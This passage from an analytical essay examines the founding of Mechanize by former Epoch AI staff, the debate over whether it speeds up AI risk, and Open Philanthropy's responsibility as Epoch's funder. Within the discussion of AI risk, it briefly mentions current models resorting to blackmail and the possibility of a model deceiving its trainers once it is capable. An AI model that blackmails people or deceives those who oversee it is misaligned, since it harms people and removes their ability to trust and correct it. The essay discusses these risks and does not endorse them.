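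The commenter then imagined a lawyer who joins an environmental group called Treehuggers. The group trains the lawyer for several years, and the lawyer gains skill and a reputation there before moving straight to a well-paid job at Big Timber. The commenter would call that lawyer something of a traitor, even if no contract forbade the move.

Part of this comparison fits well. Epoch gave the founders experience, contacts and a reputation for understanding AI progress, which probably helped them with investors and customers, and the financial reward was large. But Treehuggers exists to oppose companies like Big Timber, whereas Epoch worked for AI companies and later said it was neutral on whether AI progress is good. Former officials also usually know the restrictions before they accept the job. The commenter saw some of these difficulties and would "probably acquit" Barnett, but warned others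 against treating that as a general rule.

Leong's own argument, which did not depend on the funder's wishes, was that an AI forecasting organisation benefits from employing people who disagree about the risks and from outsiders sharing information freely with them. If employees who are sceptical of the risks use what they learn to profit from faster AI, outsiders will share less and funders will be warier of paying for staff with such mixed views. Leong called this "burning of the commons". The damage is real if people did confide in Epoch's staff for the sake of safety, but Leong gave no example of anyone who had.

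The three founders' positions differ. Barnett had made his views public, so people who worked with him could hardly claim that he had misled them. Besiroglu helped set up Epoch and was one of its leaders while it raised money from people worried about AI. One critic concluded that Besiroglu had behaved badly but was unsure about Barnett. The judgement against Besiroglu holds only if he gave donors a false impression of Epoch's aims or his own, and the critic was only guessing that he had. In its launch announcement, at least, Epoch did not promise to slow AI.

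On the public evidence, the founders broke no agreement. They may still have owed the people who had supported their work some warning, or a longer gap before starting the company, but nobody had made that a rule beforehand.

### Does the company do harm whatever its founders owed?

The history of the grants was secondary for many critics, who mainly objected that Mechanize would make AI more capable sooner and so raise the chance of a catastrophe. They argued that AI was already advancing very fast and that safety research needed time to catch up. Some became more alarmed when the company turned to software engineering, because AI systems that write software can help build better AI systems.

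Barnett answered that a "software singularity", in which AI improves its own software at an ever faster rate, was unlikely. He saw software engineering mainly as a large and growing share of white-collar pay, and thought automating it would be valuable in the same way as automating other jobs. He added that he would expect the work to do more good than harm even if such a singularity were likely. His case therefore depends mostly on how dangerous he thinks advanced AI would be.

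In November 2025, the founders set out their view of the danger from AI in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book compares training an AI to evolution, which gave humans tastes that nobody could have predicted, such as a love of ice cream. The founders objected that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which hold very little information compared with its brain and nothing of what it learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, so they expected it to control the result much more closely. They compared training to a child's upbringing, which predicts fairly well what the adult will consider wrong.

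They also rejected the claim that engineers will get only one chance to make a superhuman AI safe. They argued that AI systems will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, and that developers can find and correct problems at each stage, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The founders thought the book's examples of bad behaviour by current models, such as blackmail and antisemitism, looked human rather than alien.

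One forum reader replied that an AI with ordinary human selfishness could be disastrous if it were far more intelligent than everyone else. Another argued that a model might show some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who train it, only once it was very capable, so the absence of that behaviour in earlier models would be weak evidence of safety. The essay is aimed at people who think extinction is nearly certain, but many of Mechanize's critics do not think so. One critic who thought the risk was low wrote that even a 1 in 1,000 chance would be very bad.

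Another defence is that one startup hardly changes the pace of AI. A forum commenter noted that Mechanize might fail. The founders went further in their essay "The future of AI is already written", claiming that technologies emerge when the conditions are right and that attempts to steer them only delay the inevitable. Luke Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that societies can choose to develop some technologies before others. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objected that the founders ignored the possibility that humanity could get better at making such choices together, and dismissed their essay as a clever excuse.

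The founders' argument is hard to reconcile with their own ambitions. If people can delay a technology, they can presumably also hasten it, which is what Mechanize set out to do. Google's interest suggests Mechanize had some success. At $1.5 billion, Google would have been paying about $43 million for each of Mechanize's 35 staff, and it was not hiring all of them. That does not prove Mechanize sped up AI as a whole, since Google was trying to catch up with its rivals. But Mechanize's earlier sales to several leading developers could have helped them all, and a stronger Google may push the others to move faster.

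Even a slight acceleration of automation could matter a great deal, so the size of Mechanize does not settle the argument. Suppose the company brought full automation forward by one day, and losing that day of preparation raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million. By the founders' own figure, a day of the world's labour is worth about $164 billion. With about eight billion people alive, the added risk would be equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths. The one-day speedup and the one-in-a-million risk are invented for illustration. A speedup like this could do a lot of good if the founders are right that the risk is very small, or a lot of harm if their critics are right.

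## What responsibility did Open Philanthropy bear?

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have commented publicly on Mechanize, either under its old name or as Coefficient Giving. Outsiders can only infer its view from what its staff wrote before Mechanize was founded and from its later grants.

The most relevant earlier statement is Muehlhauser's forum post of November 2024, which also dealt with disagreements between the funder and its grantees. He wrote that a grant did not mean Open Philanthropy endorsed everything about the recipient. He called it "fine and normal" that Open Philanthropy had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with its fundamental premises, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. He generally favoured technological progress but put superhuman AI in the same group as nuclear weapons and synthetic pathogens, which he thought needed extensive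 safety measures.

Five months before Mechanize, Open Philanthropy had accepted that some of its grantees would reject its view of AI risk. Muehlhauser did not say what Open Philanthropy would do if such grantees left to speed up AI.

### Could it have known?

The founders, especially Barnett, had not hidden their opinions. One forum commenter thought a long recorded debate between Barnett and Erdil should have been a clue, because by the last hour they were close to mocking the traditional arguments about AI risk. A reader replying to Kulveit also had the impression that the founders held their views well before they started the company, though someone answered that those views had shifted somewhat.

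Sevilla's views matter more for judging the funder, because he stayed on as Epoch's director. He wrote on the forum that he had co-founded Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, but that he changed his mind often and could not easily announce every change. The clearest earlier sign that forum readers found was a January 2025 post in which Sevilla called slowing AI development a mistake. The reader who found it did not think funders should have been able to recognise his views long before.

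Sevilla set out his position in full only after Mechanize launched. In a post on X, he gave 2045 as his median date for nearly full automation of society and put the chance that AI would be net bad for humans at 15%. He was concerned about a few people gaining too much power and about "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of society as AI takes over more of its work. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover. He opposed export controls on AI technology and, on balance, supported faster development so that people could benefit sooner. He stressed that these were his own views and that Epoch's staff disagreed among themselves.

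Open Philanthropy made its 2022 and 2023 grants before there was any clear public sign of the views Sevilla would later hold. The signs were much clearer by early 2025. Even then, knowing that several senior people doubted the risks would not have told Open Philanthropy that three of them would start a company, and there is no public evidence that it heard of the plan before the announcement.

Open Philanthropy, however, was in a better position to ask Epoch for information than anyone on the forum, because it was Epoch's main funder. One commenter thought that if the staff's views worried the funders, it was partly up to the funders to ask for more information or demand some guarantee, but added that they might have done so privately.

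Some of the surprise came from how outsiders had classified Epoch. In *You Better Mechanize* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it an "AI Safety organization", and Dyos described it as an AI governance institution. Epoch had also raised money and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the forum's readers could reasonably assume it shared some of their concerns. Open Philanthropy had less excuse for misunderstanding Epoch, because it had presumably read Epoch's proposals and talked to its leaders.

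### The argument over Sevilla's motives

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, believed that Sevilla sincerely wanted to reduce existential risk, though not as his only motive. He thought they disagreed about facts, such as which dangers were likely and what would help. Another LessWrong commenter thought Sevilla had plainly rejected concern about existential risk. Sevilla had written that he "selfishly" cared about his friends and family benefiting from AI, and that a ten-year difference in its arrival could greatly affect his older relatives' health. He said he would not endanger them, or the rest of the current generation, for a small reduction in the chance of a very bad long-term outcome.

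Sevilla's defenders replied that a person can care about two things and still refuse to give up much of one for a little of the other. They also pointed out that some people count gradual disempowerment as an existential risk. One defender cited the 15% figure as proof that Sevilla took such risks seriously, but this stretched what Sevilla had said, because a future that is net bad for humans could be much milder than extinction. Mowshowitz took a middle position, saying that Sevilla cared about safety and also had strong reasons to want faster AI.

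Asked about a hypothetical, Sevilla said he would not accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider it if the risk fell by a factor of 100, and he did not think anyone faced this choice. A century's delay would spare people alive today nearly all of the danger from AI, but it would also deny them nearly all of the benefit. For later generations, a risk 14 percentage points lower would be well worth the delay. Many people who fund work on existential risk do so largely for the sake of those later generations.

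One forum commenter argued that Sevilla's job, like a politician's, should have required more impartiality, because work on AI can impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Another replied that nothing Epoch did could help Sevilla's relatives in particular, and that nobody objects when politicians say they want a better world for their children. The first commenter answered that people over about 50 have more to gain from taking risks to get AI soon, so favouring older relatives would still bias the decision.

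Open Philanthropy therefore could not count on Epoch's director to turn down a project merely because it might speed up AI, though none of this proves that Epoch's data was slanted.

### Should it have screened staff or set conditions?

Chris Leong, who had called the founders' move a "burning of the commons", argued that forecasting organisations should be more careful about whom they hire, because people keep the skills and influence they gain from a job after they leave it. Leong also expected Epoch to have more trouble raising money, because funders who worried about existential risk now had less reason to believe its work did more good than harm.

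An Epoch employee replied that this attitude would lead to "an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people will naturally use what they learn for the purposes they think best, and that it would be bad for the AI safety community to rely only on forecasts from its own advocates. Leong agreed that everyone should listen to the best forecasters whatever their beliefs, but considered funding them a separate decision. The two are hard to separate in Epoch's case, because many of its forecasts might not exist without its main funder.

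Screening would also have had to cover Epoch's leaders, because Besiroglu was already associate director when Epoch launched. One LessWrong commenter thought Epoch's mistake was to take on harmful projects, such as tests of how well AI can use a computer, and to give Besiroglu the power to pursue them. To keep him out of the leadership, Open Philanthropy would have had to reject a founder of the organisation it was funding before he had done anything its critics would object to.

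Other traits may be better to screen for than beliefs. One forum commenter suggested that a strong attraction to money or a lack of self-awareness could predict this kind of departure better than a person's philosophy. Another worried that people who are optimistic about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, an incentive that a nonprofit can do little about.

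Leong's compromise was to hire people with varied beliefs but restrict what they do later. Leong posted a version written by ChatGPT and fully endorsed it. The ChatGPT version compared forecasters to journalists, who can hold different political views and still agree not to take bribes from the people they cover. Under the proposal, researchers could think AI's risks were exaggerated but would accept social norms, and possibly contracts, against leaving to found a company that speeds up AI.

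Many jurisdictions limit or refuse to enforce agreements not to compete with a former employer. The proposal acknowledged this, and a critic called such contracts "onerous and probably illegal". A social norm would avoid this legal problem, but the critic thought that a norm strong enough to stop anyone would also drive away the people whose dissent Epoch needed.

Such a restriction could distort a forecast. Suppose ten researchers expect human-level AI in 10 years and ten expect it in 30, for an average of 20. Those with the longer forecasts are less worried and more interested in starting companies, and six of them refuse the restriction. The average of the remaining fourteen is about 16 years, a drop of more than four years even though nobody has changed their mind.

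A narrower rule would cover only confidential information. One commenter contrasted a doctor's duty to keep patients' records private with a general duty never to use what you learn against the interests of those who taught you. The general duty would be awkward because people who left OpenAI over safety concerns could then use their experience only in ways that OpenAI approved of. When the commenter pressed Leong on what the founders had misused, Leong answered that they were "recklessly accelerating AI". That objection is to the company itself, so a confidentiality rule would not address it.

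Open Philanthropy could have asked Epoch for written rules on confidential information and a requirement that staff tell the director once they began planning a business. If it never did, it missed an easy precaution that did not depend on anyone's beliefs. These conditions would not have prevented Mechanize, but they could have settled some of the later questions about what its founders did while still at Epoch.

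Open Philanthropy could also have relied less on one organisation. Leong was surprised that nobody had funded a competitor that people could trust with sensitive findings about AI progress. Someone from Epoch replied that METR, the AI Futures Project and several other groups already did overlapping work, and that more competition would be welcome.

### Did the work help AI developers too?

The grants would be open to criticism even if every Epoch employee had stayed, because a benchmark gives AI developers a target whether or not they train on its problems. A LessWrong commenter thought Open Philanthropy was "a little on the hook" for this reason. The commenter argued that Epoch turns tasks at which people still beat AI into tests, and that companies then work to raise their scores.

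Safety researchers need the same scores to judge how soon a dangerous ability might appear. In 2025, Epoch AI helped METR build a software engineering benchmark. That year it also ran software engineering evaluations for Blitzy, a company that sells AI coding tools, and studied trends in reinforcement learning for the investment firm Sequoia. Such work takes much the same skills whether the client wants to measure a risk or improve a product.

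Sevilla argued in his defence that people could find Epoch's work useful without sharing his opinions. He pointed out that both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* relied heavily on it, although he disagreed with them. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman, with human extinction as one possible ending. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also predicted very rapid progress. According to Epoch AI, Aschenbrenner later gave it $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark.

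These examples show that people alarmed by AI used Epoch's data, as Open Philanthropy had hoped. They are weaker evidence that the data slowed AI development or made it safer. *Situational Awareness* warned about the dangers but also urged the United States to stay ahead of China, and a reader could take it as a reason to build AI faster.

The balance probably differs between Epoch's products. AI companies know how much computing power they use, so they learn little about their own models from Epoch's estimates of training compute, though they and investors can learn about rivals. Governments and researchers have few other sources. Benchmarks are more useful to developers, especially FrontierMath, because OpenAI could see most of its problems and solutions. Nobody appears to have measured how much sooner AI systems gained any ability because of an Epoch benchmark, and OpenAI was rich enough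 to pay someone else to write hard mathematics problems.

Open Philanthropy must have known about this double use when it paid for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, because Epoch had publicly explained OpenAI's role two months earlier. The money was for comparing models with human mathematicians, which helps outsiders interpret the scores. But the funding also made a benchmark owned largely by OpenAI more valuable.

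How much this matters depends partly on when superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, might arrive. *You Better Mechanize* calls data for automating jobs "dual use" and argues that helping AI do ordinary work could make sense if superintelligence is far away, as the Mechanize founders believed. If it is close, the same work leaves less time to prepare. Mowshowitz was writing about Mechanize's products, but his argument also applies to benchmarks that developers use to improve their models. A funder that expects dangerous AI soon therefore has more reason to avoid paying for such benchmarks, but it also needs their results more urgently.

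### What if a grantee's views change?

One forum commenter asked whether Epoch should have returned its unspent donations, or passed them on to other projects, if its views had changed since it raised the money. The commenter did not claim that Epoch had done anything wrong, but worried that donors might have paid for several years of work by an organisation concerned about safety that became less concerned before the work was finished.

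In early 2023, Epoch AI asked for $6.07 million to cover October 2023 to September 2025, both in its *2022 Impact Report* and on the Effective Altruism Forum. It had 13 staff at the time, equivalent to nine working full-time. Open Philanthropy's grant of April 2023 was about 14% larger than the full amount Epoch had asked for.

The budget for the second year was $3.42 million. If Epoch spent it evenly, about $2.6 million remained at the start of January 2025, the month in which Sevilla called slowing AI a mistake, and about $1.6 million remained when Mechanize launched in mid-April. These figures are rough because Epoch had other income and its spending may not have followed the budget. The size of any refund would depend on when the change happened, and Sevilla described a gradual one.

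The commenter compared Epoch to a progressive campaign group that moves to the moderate left and should not use its old donors' money to promote its new position. But Epoch had raised money to do research, not to promote a political position. Its 2023 appeal promised to help people govern AI better by studying the timing of new developments and "which levers can be used to influence AI progress". Open Philanthropy described the research it was funding as a way "to better understand the pace of progress" in AI. Epoch kept producing that research, which the commenter accepted was a strong argument against a refund. Nanda likewise saw the arrangement as a fair trade between parties whose values only partly overlapped.

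The case for a refund would be stronger if Epoch had privately assured Open Philanthropy that it would avoid speeding up AI, or if it had stopped doing the promised research. There is no public evidence of either. Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had recently decided to focus on AI, should then repay donors who had supported its other work. Requiring refunds in such cases would discourage organisations from admitting they had changed their minds.

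Shorter grants would reduce the problem, because a funder could reconsider before committing much money. But they make it hard for a nonprofit to hire people, and they give the funder more power over what the nonprofit says. Many effective altruist groups had wanted longer grants after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor. The commenter thought long grants were riskier in AI than in a stable field such as malaria prevention, because AI and people's opinions of it change quickly.

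### What does the later funding show?

Open Philanthropy made its $8.5 million grant in April 2025, but the month alone does not show whether it decided before or after Mechanize was announced on 17 April. A grant of that size probably took weeks or months to consider, so much of the work may have come before the announcement. The published dates are also imprecise. For another grant, Epoch and Good Ventures give dates ten months apart.

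The 2026 grants are much better evidence. Coefficient Giving made the first of them eleven months after the launch, when the founders' plans and Sevilla's views were both public. About 87% of that year's money was for general support. The funder gave Epoch its largest grant yet and let Epoch choose how to spend the money. If it had lost confidence in Epoch's judgement, it could have paid only for specific projects, such as the data center tracker. Coefficient Giving has not publicly mentioned any new conditions on the money.

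Leong's prediction about fundraising has not come true so far. Epoch AI also lists two donations in 2026 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder concerned about existential risk.

These grants do not mean that Coefficient Giving approves of Mechanize. It may have blamed the founders rather than Epoch, or thought Epoch was a safer grantee after they left. It may also have disliked some of Epoch's projects and still thought its data worth funding. However, it can no longer say it did not know what Epoch's director believed or what former employees might do with their experience. It would therefore bear more responsibility for any similar company that comes out of Epoch than it did for Mechanize.
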